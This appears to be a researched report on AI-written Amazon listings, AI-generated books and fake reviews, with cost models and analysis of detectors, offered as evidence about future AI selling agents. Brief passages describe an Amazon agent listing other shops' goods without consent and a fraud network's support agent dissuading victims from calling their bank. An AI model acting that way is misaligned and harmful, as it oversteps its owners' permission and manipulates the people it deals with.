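# AI-written product listings, fake reviews and fake shops as early evidence of harm from AI selling agents

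## What was automated in online selling, and how it could be evidence about AI agents

A person who wants to sell goods online can join a marketplace such as Amazon, where many outside sellers offer goods, or use a store builder such as Shopify, which lets anyone set up a separate shop under their own name. Either way, the buyer sees the product through a listing, a page with its title, description, pictures and price. There is usually also a star rating, the average of the scores that earlier customers left with their reviews. Buyers cannot handle the goods or meet the seller, so they rely heavily on the listing and the reviews.

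Since 2023, sellers have used language models (AI systems that write text from instructions, such as the one behind ChatGPT) to produce listings, reviews and the contents of whole shops. Some did so to deceive buyers. Over the same years, AI companies began connecting language models to tools such as web browsers and payment systems to make AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Some people then predicted that agents would soon run shops, including dishonest ones, by themselves. The cases of deception since 2023 are the closest available evidence for checking those predictions. How useful they are depends on what the software did in each case.

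### The steps of selling

Selling involves seven steps: choosing the goods, writing the page, advertising it, gathering reviews, taking payment, delivering, and handling complaints. Software took over some of these long before language models. Card networks and payment firms handle the money, and in dropshipping the seller holds no stock and a supplier posts each order straight to the buyer. Dropshipping is legal unless it misleads buyers. Most of a dropshipper's remaining work is writing descriptions, advertisements, replies to angry customers and, if the seller is dishonest, fake reviews, all of which language models made cheap to produce.

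A selling agent does a seller's work, including the decisions, whereas a model used as a writing tool only produces the text a person asks for. A seller who asks a language model to describe a garden hose still chooses the hose, checks and corrects the description, and puts the hose on sale. If the seller instead tells an agent to make money from garden goods, the agent searches suppliers' catalogues, picks the hose, writes the page, sets the price and answers the complaints, and the seller may never see any of it.

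A case between these two is easy to misread. A seller can write a short script that feeds ten thousand product names to a language model and posts whatever comes back. Nobody reads the pages, so from the outside a machine seems to run the shop. But the script only applies one decision, made by a person, to every product.

### How far agentic commerce had come by late 2026

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents carry out some of the steps for one or both sides. On the selling side, the clearest example is Amazon's Seller Assistant, which launched in 2023 to answer sellers' questions. Amazon later let it act on request, so that it could change a price when a seller asked and gave permission. In September 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced workflows that run continuously and can restock or reprice while the seller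 is logged out. Sellers set the limits in advance, and the system keeps a record of what it did. Westmoreland, the Amazon vice president responsible for sellers' experience, said the assistant has hundreds of thousands of active users and that sellers accept its recommendations more than 90% of the time. That rate could equally mean that the advice is good or that sellers click "accept" without much thought. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, asked who approves the actions an assistant takes while the seller sleeps. In Amazon's design, the seller approves them once, when setting the limits.

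The store builder BigCommerce and its partner Firmly also began to offer merchants an AI agent for their own websites in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). This agent and Amazon's assistant both work inside a business that a person has already set up.

Shopping agents, which find or buy goods for a customer, had drawn more publicity. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 13 November, describes a way for the company's agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint. Only then does the card network issue a token, a stand-in card number for the purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). OpenAI started with American subscribers to its Pro plan.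 It expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

Retailers have also set their own conditions for AI agents. Walmart planned to offer customers a choice from November between confirming each of an agent's purchases themselves and setting it a limit of $50, $100 or $200. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026). The same article reported that agents can readily use the product data of 15% of merchants. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry keeps them off its own checkout and Amazon blocks outside agents altogether (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026). Amazon's refusal matters most because 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted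 purchases were still completed on its website.

Amazon also tried to keep agents out through the courts, so far without success. In March 2026 it won an order against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon, but a federal appeals court threw the order out on 4 August. The court reasoned that American hacking law punishes a person who gains access to a computer without authorization, and that the person gaining access is the user, because the assistant is a tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The decision concerns access to computers and does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, let alone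 who is responsible for an agent that sells.

There was no agreed standard for liability. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports on an industry panel in June where Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya described liability as "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company". Other panelists said fraud, refunds and returns were unsettled, and one expected merchants to bear the losses, as they do in most online card purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, which came later, eases the problem a little by preserving the card's protections for eligible disputes and recording what the user approved. That record will be less useful if users stop approving each purchase.

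Shoppers made little use of AI assistants, which supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). A survey by the card network Visa (2026) found that only 23% of American consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them. A test that Visa published in November gives some grounds for distrust. In it, 22 models each had three attempts at 15 shopping tasks. The models had to find out through conversation what the customer needed, and buy nothing if nothing fitted. They passed 57.2% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, or roughly 23 unsound purchases per 100 runs. Visa had not yet tested checkout and payment.

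### Why cheap listings change the trade

The economics of mass listing need only a little arithmetic. A listing pays if the sales it can expect, multiplied by the margin on each sale, exceed what it costs to put up:

q × m > c

where q is the expected number of sales, m the margin and c the cost of the listing. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the seller keeps $10 on each sale after paying the supplier. If a listing costs $5, because a freelancer writes it, it needs half a sale on average. If it costs 1 cent, it needs one sale per thousand listings. A thousand $5 listings cost $5,000 and break even at 500 sales, whereas a thousand 1-cent listings cost $10 and break even at one. At $5 the seller has good reason to find out whether anybody wants the product. At 1 cent, finding out costs more than listing it.

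Cheap text alone does not achieve this. Language models don't remove the cost of buying and photographing goods, so the arithmetic applies most strongly where dropshipping has already done so. The effect also weakens as more sellers adopt the approach, because more listings compete for the same buyers and q falls for everyone.

Platforms and regulators enter through two further terms. Let r be the chance that the platform removes a listing before it has sold anything, f the chance that a listing brings a penalty on the seller, and F the size of that penalty. The listing now pays if

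(1 − r) × q × m > c + f × F

The table continues the invented example, with a removal rate of 90% and a $1,000 penalty for one listing in ten thousand, which averages 10 cents per listing.

| Sales each listing would have to make if it stayed up | $5 listing | 1-cent listing |
|---|---|---|
| No removal, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Removal of nine in ten | 5 | 0.01 |
| Expected penalty of 10 cents | 0.51 | 0.011 |
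| Both | 5.1 | 0.11 |

Removing 90% of listings multiplies the break-even point by ten, but the bulk seller's starts so low that prospects of one sale per hundred listings are still enough. The penalty barely changes the break-even point for the $5 listing but raises it elevenfold for the 1-cent listing, because the bulk seller takes the same small risk again with every page.

A platform can change nearly every term. It raises r when it looks harder for bad listings, and lowers q when its search pushes doubtful ones down. It can raise c by charging a fee for each listing. A fee of 10 cents has the same effect as the penalty in the table and requires no detection, though honest sellers pay it too. The platform can also close accounts or withhold earnings, which act as penalties. But a marketplace that takes a commission also earns money from dubious sales, until refunds and lost trust outweigh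 the commission.

A regulator mainly influences f and F. F is easy to raise on paper, but f depends on finding the seller, and F cannot exceed what the seller has within the regulator's reach. A fine against a shop that closes next week with an empty account is therefore close to zero, whatever the statute allows. This gives regulators a reason to turn to platforms and toolmakers, which are easier to find and have more to lose. The buyer's loss enters the formula only through a refund, a penalty or a bad review.

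### Reading the cases as evidence

An agent could reduce the work that a language model by itself leaves to a person. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) predicts that agents will build convincing websites, arrange hosting and payment services, forge compliance documents and invent company identities, and that fraudsters will start thousands of targeted operations in minutes. Visa sells payment security, so it has an interest in the threat. Its main figure for criminals' interest is a rise of more than 450% in dark-web posts that mention "AI Agent", which measures discussion rather than use. *Agentic Commerce* also describes one concrete discovery, a network of fraudulent websites on which a conversational agent posed as customer support and could dissuade victims from calling their bank. The software had taken over the handling of complaints, but this doesn't show who or what planned the rest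 of the operation.

Four questions help to fix what any such case can show about selling agents.

1. Which steps of selling were automated?
2. Who decided: a person for each item, a person once for thousands of items, or an agent?
3. What exposed the abuse?
4. Who bore the consequences?

The second question matters most. If a person chose to deceive and used a model to write faster, the case is evidence about cheap text and is relevant to agents only through the cost formula. If the software itself chose what to list or claim, as an Amazon agent did when it listed other shops' goods without their consent, the case is directly relevant to agents. The third question matters because an abuse that was discovered through a clumsy mistake may go unnoticed once the software stops making that mistake. The possible answers to the fourth question are the seller, the platform, the maker of the AI tool,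 the buyer, and the deployer, meaning the business that puts an agent to work.

The known cases are a biased sample because they came to light when something went wrong. Nobody has a reason to investigate a shop whose machine-written pages are accurate, or a skilful fraud that no victim has recognised. The known cases therefore lean towards careless and unlucky sellers, and they cannot be used to estimate how often sellers who use AI deceive or how often deceivers get caught. They can show that something is possible, how someone did it, and what gave it away. Tests in which researchers set agents to sell and observe them avoid this particular bias, but the setting is artificial.

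The other limit is that AI-written text is not necessarily fraudulent. Amazon gives sellers an AI tool for improving their listings, and a seller with poor English may produce a more accurate page with a model's help than without it. A page is deceptive if it makes a false statement or gives a false impression about the goods, the seller or the reviewer, and people were already writing such pages before 2023. A review is fake if it misrepresents who wrote it or what they experienced, whether a person or a machine supplied the words. Even if software reliably detects machine-written text, someone still has to compare each page with the goods and the people behind it to find out whether it is deceptive.

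## Amazon listings titled with chatbot error messages, 2024

In January 2024, social media users first drew attention to Amazon listings titled with chatbot error messages by sharing screenshots of them, according to Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title, 'I'm sorry'* (2024). The title of one dresser began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy". OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and language models reply this way when a request conflicts with their rules or leaves out something they need. Someone had apparently asked a model for a product title, and its refusal was published instead.

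Tangermann collected more examples for the technology site Futurism in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*. Listings for an outdoor sofa and a bicycle pannier also mentioned OpenAI's policy. The title of a bamboo lounger was an apology for not supplying "the requested analysis", and a listing for what looked like a polyurethane hose contained a refusal because the task required trademarked brand names. Other pages had unfilled blanks, including one that listed the uses of six outdoor chairs as "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]". The text on the dresser's page listed two drawers, but the picture showed three.

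### How a refusal becomes a title

None of the sellers explained how they worked, so their process has to be inferred from the mistakes. Most likely they posted in bulk with a short script that sent each product's data from a supplier's spreadsheet to the model and copied the reply into the title column, even when the reply was a refusal.

Several details fit this account. The dresser's title ended in "users-Brown", as if a program had attached the color to whatever text came back. The refusal about trademarks suggests that the supplier's data contained brand names. A weightlifting accessory's title included a request for "the specific product or context", which a model might write in response to an empty row of data. The chair description, with its blanks, looks like a template that a model wrote without product details, though the seller may have asked for a template and forgotten to fill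 it in.

The pages show only that text that looked like a chatbot's reply reached the public and that nobody corrected it first. Tangermann inferred that sellers were using ChatGPT, skipping the proofreading and trying to rank higher in search results. The missing proofreading is hard to dispute. The use of ChatGPT is less certain, because other companies' writing tools also run on OpenAI's models, and the motive is a plausible guess. The bulk processing is also an inference, since a careless person could paste one refusal by hand.

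The best support for bulk processing comes from eBay. ChannelX's trade-press article *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* described a seller there with one such title among 360,000 listings, far more than a small business could write by hand. The Amazon sellers' stock also suggests bulk processing. FOPEAS, which sold the dresser, offered boat compasses, corn cob strippers and pelvic floor strengtheners, a range that looks more like a supplier's catalogue than a shopkeeper's choice. ChannelX had no reason to think that buyers would not receive their goods. The dresser listing misstated the number of drawers, but the refusals could hardly have deceived anyone. If the reconstruction is right, the software made no commercial decision.

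### What a search for refusals can count

Amazon told Futurism that it had removed the listings and was "further enhancing our systems". It did not say whether it had acted against the sellers. A Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024) found that a new search in the following days turned up others, including the weightlifting accessory, and Amazon removed those too. Amazon had no rule against using AI on product pages, but the sellers had broken its rule that a title must at least identify the product.

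The Post's reporters found similar messages on eBay, the blogging platform Medium, X and a site for digital wallpapers. McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had been searching for such phrases since the previous April and had found them on hundreds of supposed news sites. Sadeghi thought many more sites probably used AI-generated text, because much of it contains no error message.

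Nobody knows what share of machine-written titles come out as visible refusals, so the total number of machine-written titles is hard to estimate from the refusals found. If a search found 20 refusals and one machine-written title in a hundred were a refusal, there would be about 2,000 machine-written titles. At the eBay seller's apparent rate of one in 360,000, there would be more than seven million. Even the eBay rate is uncertain, since AI may not have written all of that seller's titles and other refusals may have gone unnoticed.

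The share also changes as soon as sellers learn of the problem. A seller can add one line to the script to skip any reply containing "sorry" or "OpenAI", which removes the evidence without making the seller any more careful. Amazon can run the same check, and ChannelX reported that Amazon had already filtered out similar titles. The remaining pages sound sensible but may still be wrong, so a drop in refusals can't show that sellers have started reading what they publish.

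Pictures can mislead buyers without leaving any phrase to search for. *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025), a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, describes eBay ornaments that look three-dimensional in the AI-generated picture but are listed as two-dimensional in the full title. Some mug listings use terms such as "crystal-like", from which an attentive buyer can infer that the mug is not crystal. Because the text of such a listing may be accurate while the picture shows a different object, a check has to compare the two.

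### The flood of books

Books are the one kind of product on Amazon for which researchers have measured AI-written text on a large scale. Authors can publish there through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. Because a book's text is the product itself, a bad paragraph in a field guide, for example, can do more harm than a bad title on a dresser listing.

In August 2023 the technology news outlet 404 Media reported that Amazon was selling AI-generated mushroom guides and cookbooks aimed at beginners. The New York Mycological Society warned that such books could "mean life or death", since a novice who trusts a wrong identification may eat a poisonous mushroom. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that some of the guides appeared to have human experts as their authors. These guides are a clearer case of deception than the furniture listings because they gave buyers a false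 reason to trust the advice. People who knew mushrooms raised the alarm, which beginners had little chance of doing themselves.

The next month, Amazon began requiring publishers to tell it about AI-generated content and lowered its limit on how many new titles they could create. The new limit was three a day, with exceptions available on request, Publishers Weekly reported. Amazon would not say what the earlier limit had been, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. Amazon presented the change as a precaution, and the Authors Guild (2023), an American writers' organization, quoted it as saying it had not seen a spike in publishing. Amazon told the Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi) that it had deliberately left the number unpublished so that it could respond as the situation changed. The limit also covered "low-content" books such as blank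 journals.

Amazon can limit daily uploads without using a detector or accusing anyone. To judge a text, it must decide whether a machine wrote it or whether it is any good, and it will sometimes be wrong. In the cost formula, the limit leaves the cost of each listing unchanged but caps how many low-cost listings one account can upload, so a publisher who wants more must pay for another account or ask for an exception. The limit also obstructs honest publishers with large backlists, which is presumably why Amazon allows exceptions. It does not stop a bad book uploaded within the limit, such as a single dangerous mushroom guide.

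A limit of three books a day is also high. It allows 1,095 books a year, and about 3,300 accounts publishing at that rate could produce 300,000 titles a month. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that a romance author known as "Coral Hart" released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year. At about four a week, even that output would not have reached the limit.

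It is unknown whether the limit slowed the flow of new e-books onto Amazon. The number kept rising after the limit took effect, from about 140,000–150,000 a month in 2023 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It might have risen faster without the limit. Amazon said its internal metrics did not show this growth but would not share its figures, according to FlowingData's (2026) summary of a New York Times investigation. Amazon could largely settle the question of the limit's effect by publishing how many accounts reach it each day.

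The details of the limit have also changed. Amazon's *Create a Book*, a help page for self-publishers, mentions a limit but gives no number. In The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, the journalist Andrew Lawler reports a limit of ten titles per author per week and describes an apparent author who published 13 in one week. The books covered archaeology and ancient history and reworked subjects Lawler had written about. He concluded that Whiting was a pseudonym for AI-written text. Amazon declined to comment. It may have granted an exception, the account may have created the titles earlier and released them together, or the limit may have failed.

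The Whiting books had none of the mistakes found in the January 2024 listings. One covers the subject for which the archaeologist Eric Cline is best known, and he conceded that it "reads beautifully and is accurate", though it had no footnotes or bibliography. Reviewers praised the books. Lawler and Cline were suspicious because they knew the field and could find no trace of the author. But Lawler had nobody to sue, because Amazon keeps the publisher's identity confidential.

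### Who finds AI-written books, and how many there are

Readers sometimes notice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) used a language model to score how strongly reviewers suspected AI authorship in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews voiced this suspicion, compared with 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers pointed to solid evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Much of this suspicion did not show in star ratings. The most heavily suspected book still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Because the study measured suspicion, its percentages do not estimate how many books were written by AI.

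Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran an AI-text detector on more than 50,000 randomly selected Amazon e-books. The share with detected AI text was roughly zero through 2022, rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books with almost no sales. In 20% of the novels, a detector flagged more than a quarter of the passages, which the study counted as substantial AI text. None of the novels disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

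These figures are estimates, but they are much more reliable than a count of refusals because the researchers chose the books without regard to any visible mistake. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the detector Pangram, whose reported false positive rate (the share of human texts it wrongly flags) is 0.04%. If that rate applied separately to each passage, a human-written novel with 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag. Such errors don't matter for the "substantial" group because of its 25% threshold, but they could inflate the count of books with only light AI text.

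Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased the benefit readers got from new releases by about 7% in 2025. Authors who were publishing before language models arrived have also increased their output. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. These findings are compatible, since authors may publish more while each book earns less. One weakness of the 7% estimate as a measure of buyers' welfare is that it treats purchases as a sign of value, even when readers would have declined if they had known how the book was written.

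Amazon often removes listings late. In Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024), Amazon said it blocks some books before they go on sale, removes others and suspends accounts when it sees patterns of abuse. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, replied that by the time Amazon learns of such books, the sellers have "already made some money" and moved on.

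### Amazon's own tools and rules in 2026

Amazon now offers tools for the kind of automation that sellers seem to have improvised in 2024. According to its guide for sellers, these tools can turn a few words, a picture, a web address or a whole spreadsheet into finished drafts. The spreadsheet option follows the same steps as the reconstructed script but adds a review before publication. Sellers who use the text agree that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate, complete and lawful. This makes the seller responsible, but a seller can agree without reading the drafts.

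The drafts may also contain guesses. When the seller supplies only a picture, the tool tries to fill in the missing details, which may include whether the product needs batteries. A wrong guess reads like any other fact on the page, and nobody could find it by searching for an odd phrase. Amazon reports that the tools improved listing quality by 40%, but says it judges quality partly by how often sellers accept the drafts, so a seller who accepts every draft unread would count in the tools' favor.

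Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for books require publishers to tell Amazon about "AI-generated" text, which means text that a tool created, even if the author edited it heavily. Publishers don't have to report "AI-assisted" text, which the author wrote and a tool only corrected or refined. Amazon doesn't share these reports with customers, so publishers of the novels in Chakrabarty's sample broke no Amazon rule by not mentioning AI to readers, and outsiders can't tell how many publishers reported honestly. The guidelines also ban misleading descriptions and "typically disappointing" content, whether or not AI was involved. The Press Herald reported that in 2024 Amazon began to restrict "summaries" and "workbooks" presented as companions to real books. This rule targets a familiar type of abuse, and Amazon can enforce it without proving who wrote the text.

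Amazon's guide to its listing tools has no comparable rule requiring sellers to report AI text in ordinary product listings or tell buyers about it. The guide does not support claims on software vendors' blogs that sellers face new disclosure rules.

There is also no measurement of product listings comparable to the studies of books. A product title has perhaps a dozen words, which gives a detector very little text to analyze. Amazon says that its tools generate more than 70% of the required product attributes in its store, but an attribute is a single entry such as color or style, so the figure isn't the share of listings that AI wrote. It also leaves out text that sellers produce with other companies' models.

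## AI-written reviews on Amazon: how many there are and how well they are detected

Customer reviews are usually longer than product titles, so a detector has more text to judge. Pangram Labs sells the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used on novels. In July 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reported that the company had run it on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling Amazon products, where shoppers are most likely to read them. The products came from ten categories, including baby goods, laptops, medical devices and furniture. The detector judged 909 of the reviews, or 3%, to be AI-written "with high confidence".

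These 909 AI-written reviews were more positive than the human-written reviews, with 74% giving five stars and 10% giving one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human ones. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, which tells shoppers that the reviewer bought the product, appeared on 93% of the AI-written reviews, so it does not screen them out. Spero's post gives no matching share for human reviews, so it is unclear whether people who post AI-written reviews are more or less likely to be customers.

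The share varied by category, from 1.7% for garden products to just over 5%, according to a TechRadar article about the study. The article describes the flagged reviews as "fully or partially" AI-generated, so the 3% may include reviews that people wrote and then extended with a chatbot.

The main doubt about the count is whether the reviews were long enough for the detector to judge. Pangram says its detector works on texts as short as 75 words. A random sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, described below, averaged 30 words, and only a tenth exceeded 60. Front-page reviews are probably longer than average, but Spero's post does not give their lengths. If only a third of the 30,000 were long enough, the 909 would be about 9% of the reviews the detector could assess. Best-sellers are also unusual, because thousands of honest reviews compete for their front pages, whereas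 a seller with a new product and no reviews has more reason to invent some.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when AI-written reviews are rare. Suppose 3% of reviews are AI-written, as Pangram reported, and a detector catches 95% of them. Out of 10,000 reviews, it would flag 285 of the 300 that are AI-written. It would also flag some of the 9,700 human-written reviews, and how many depends on its false positive rate.

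| False positive rate | AI-written reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 285 | 10 | 97% |
| 1% | 285 | 97 | 75% |
| 5% | 285 | 485 | 37% |

The general formula is

share of correct flags = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × e)

where p is the share of reviews that are AI-written, d the share of those that the detector catches, and e its false positive rate. A detector that clears 99 human reviews out of 100 sounds reliable, yet one in four of its flags would accuse a human writer. In the garden category, where p is 1.7%, more than one in three would. A platform that deleted reviews on the word of a detector with a 5% rate would delete more human reviews than AI-written ones.

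The same reasoning can test Pangram's total. A detector with a 3% false positive rate would flag about 900 of 30,000 reviews even if people had written every one of them. At 1%, about 290 of the 909 flags would be wrong, and at the 0.04% reported for Pangram's detector, about 12. The count therefore stands or falls with the false positive rate on short, casual text. Balázs Kovács, a Yale professor of organizational behavior, found that short texts may fool some detectors, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

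### Why a correct flag does not show a fake

An honest review that a customer has tidied up with a chatbot is not fake. Spero acknowledges that some of the flagged reviews may come from well-meaning customers who were short of time or words. Bazaarvoice, which collects and moderates reviews for more than 13,000 brands and retailers, found in its consumer research that people use AI to help edit their reviews, not to ghostwrite them. Bazaarvoice has a commercial interest in people trusting reviews, and people who post fakes are unlikely to admit it in a survey, but using AI to edit a review is ordinary behavior. Spero's post also goes too far in calling AI-generated reviews illegal under American law, because the federal rule is aimed at fake reviews.

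The star ratings give a rough idea of how many of the 909 AI-written reviews might be fake. If fake reviews always give five stars, and honest customers who use chatbots rate products as other customers do, a five-star share of 74% instead of 59% would mean that about 37% of the AI-written reviews were fake. Under the same assumptions, a one-star share of 10% instead of 22% would mean that about 55% were. Either way, AI-written fakes would make up between 1% and 2% of the sample. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the assumptions are too simple, and one of them may be quite wrong. Satisfied customers may use chatbots more than angry ones, who tend to have plenty to say already, and in that case the 909 might include no fakes.

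Some AI-written reviews are fake, such as those a service in Singapore sold to about 100 businesses. But a detector of AI-written text would miss every fake that a paid reviewer typed by hand, and until recently nearly all fakes were written that way.

### Can people or models tell the difference?

The sample of 1,000 reviews comes from Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. Before generating fakes, the researchers studied how customers write. More than half of the reviews contained a misspelling, and customers used phrases such as "worth every penny" and capitals for emphasis. They then instructed OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 to imitate these habits by varying the length, using slang sparingly and making about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The researchers mixed 25 of its reviews with 25 real ones.

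Each of 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews, shown with the product information, and was right 50.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average confidence was 67%. They called 65.8% of the human reviews real, and 64.2% of the generated ones. They were especially suspicious of glowing reviews, which helped them catch generated reviews with high ratings but also led them to reject equally enthusiastic human ones. A seller could avoid this suspicion by prompting a model for four-star reviews with a small complaint.

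Seven language models did no better, scoring between 35.6% and 50% when given the same reviews three times each. They tended to label reviews as real. xAI's Grok-3 did so for every review, and ChatGPT o1 recognized its own reviews as generated once in 75 attempts. The models were more likely to label a generated review as real if it was long, which is a problem for shopping agents that read reviews for customers.

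The experiment used only fifty reviews from one product category, and its models date from early 2025 or before. Models have probably become better at both writing and judging reviews since. The experiment also assumes that the 25 Amazon reviews were genuine because people wrote them, though some may have been paid for. Its subtitle calls fake reviews "Indistinguishable to Humans and Machines", but the results support a narrower claim, because the models had not been trained to detect fake reviews and such training greatly improves detection.

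In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) retrained RoBERTa, an older language model, to detect AI-written reviews. They used a collection of about 78,000 generated reviews of Google services and businesses. Six language models wrote these reviews in three styles and 117 tones, with positive, negative and neutral ratings, and the researchers varied the wording further with follow-up requests, paraphrasing and 50 prompts. On reviews of the kind it was trained on, the detector reached an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of generated reviews that the detector catches, and 100% is perfect.

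The detector's performance dropped when the researchers tested it on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from RAID, a benchmark of human and machine text. Sellers choose which model writes their reviews without telling the detector's maker.

Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, explain why detectors do worse on text from unfamiliar models or subjects. One kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. DetectGPT, for example, rewrites some of the words and checks whether the text becomes less predictable, as machine-written text tends to, because models favor likely words. But which words are likely depends on the model doing the measuring. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, DetectGPT scored 0.92 on text from that same model and 0.6 on text from a different one. The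 other kind of detector learns from labeled examples, and it tends to learn patterns specific to the models and subjects in those examples. Mao and colleagues propose a detector that tries to separate these patterns from whatever machine-written texts have in common. In their tests on news and reviews, it did better than existing methods on text from models it had not been trained on. They do not address the problem that a 30-word review contains little evidence for any detector to use.

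### Looking at behavior instead of text

A fake review also leaves traces outside its wording, such as which account posted it, when, and what else the account has reviewed. The best-known demonstration, *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT and studied the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on a given day in 2020, each with about 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. Sellers posted a picture of a product and agreed terms with reviewers by private message. The reviewer bought the product on Amazon, which gave the review a genuine "Verified Purchase" badge, and left five stars. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission.

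Research assistants drew a random sample of about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups. Earlier work had lacked such a list of products whose sellers had certainly tried to buy reviews. For comparison, the researchers took 2,714 competing products from the same search results. They then built a network that links two products if the same person has reviewed both. Ordinary customers are spread over millions of products, so a garden hose and a face cream seldom share several reviewers. Sellers who recruit from the same groups draw on a small pool of people, so their products are tightly linked to one another.

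The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. Network measures were better than review text, pictures, or details such as timing and star ratings at predicting which products had bought reviews. Adding all of these other features to the network measures improved predictions only slightly. The method also worked without a list of known buyers, by looking for dense clusters.

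Detection based on shared reviewers is hard to evade, because a seller who wants to leave the cluster has to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers. That is much harder than changing a suspicious phrase. Language models don't change this much, because writing the text was always a small part of the cost of a fake review on Amazon. The main costs are the goods given away, the marketplace's commission, the payment fee and any reward to the reviewer. Cheaper text matters more on sites where reviewers don't need proof of purchase.

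Network detection has a base-rate problem too. Sellers had bought reviews for more than a third of the products in the study, and in a store where that share is lower, a larger proportion of the classifier's flags would be wrong. The method may also miss sellers who recruit reviewers in several places or through brokers with large pools of accounts.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tests a detection method that uses only public information, not Amazon's private data. The method recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom the researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 belonged to products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. In a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of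 those with a verified purchase, fit patterns typical of organized recruitment. Honest customers' reviews can also fit these patterns, so the flagged reviews are not all proven fakes. Both shares are still several times Pangram's 3%, and most of the reviews date from before chatbots were in common use.

Estimates of the overall share of fake reviews range from 4% to more than 30%, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the business school's research magazine. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers and business owners still openly soliciting five-star reviews on Facebook, as well as specialized websites that coordinate people or bots.

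### What the platforms remove

Platforms also use behavior, including data that nobody else has. Amazon says its systems check each review before publication, looking at the reviewer's history, reports of abuse and whether the seller has bought advertising, which could be an innocent explanation for a sudden run of reviews. It also analyzes relationships between accounts, much as He and colleagues did, and a later statement adds sign-in activity. Amazon argues, correctly, that outside critics misjudge reviews because they cannot see these signals. The same lack of access means that outsiders have to take Amazon's results on trust.

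Amazon blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022. The table gives Amazon's later totals and those of Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses.

| Year | Suspected fakes blocked by Amazon | Fakes removed by Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 250 million | more than 3.3 million |
| 2024 | more than 275 million | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | "hundreds of millions" | 7.8 million |

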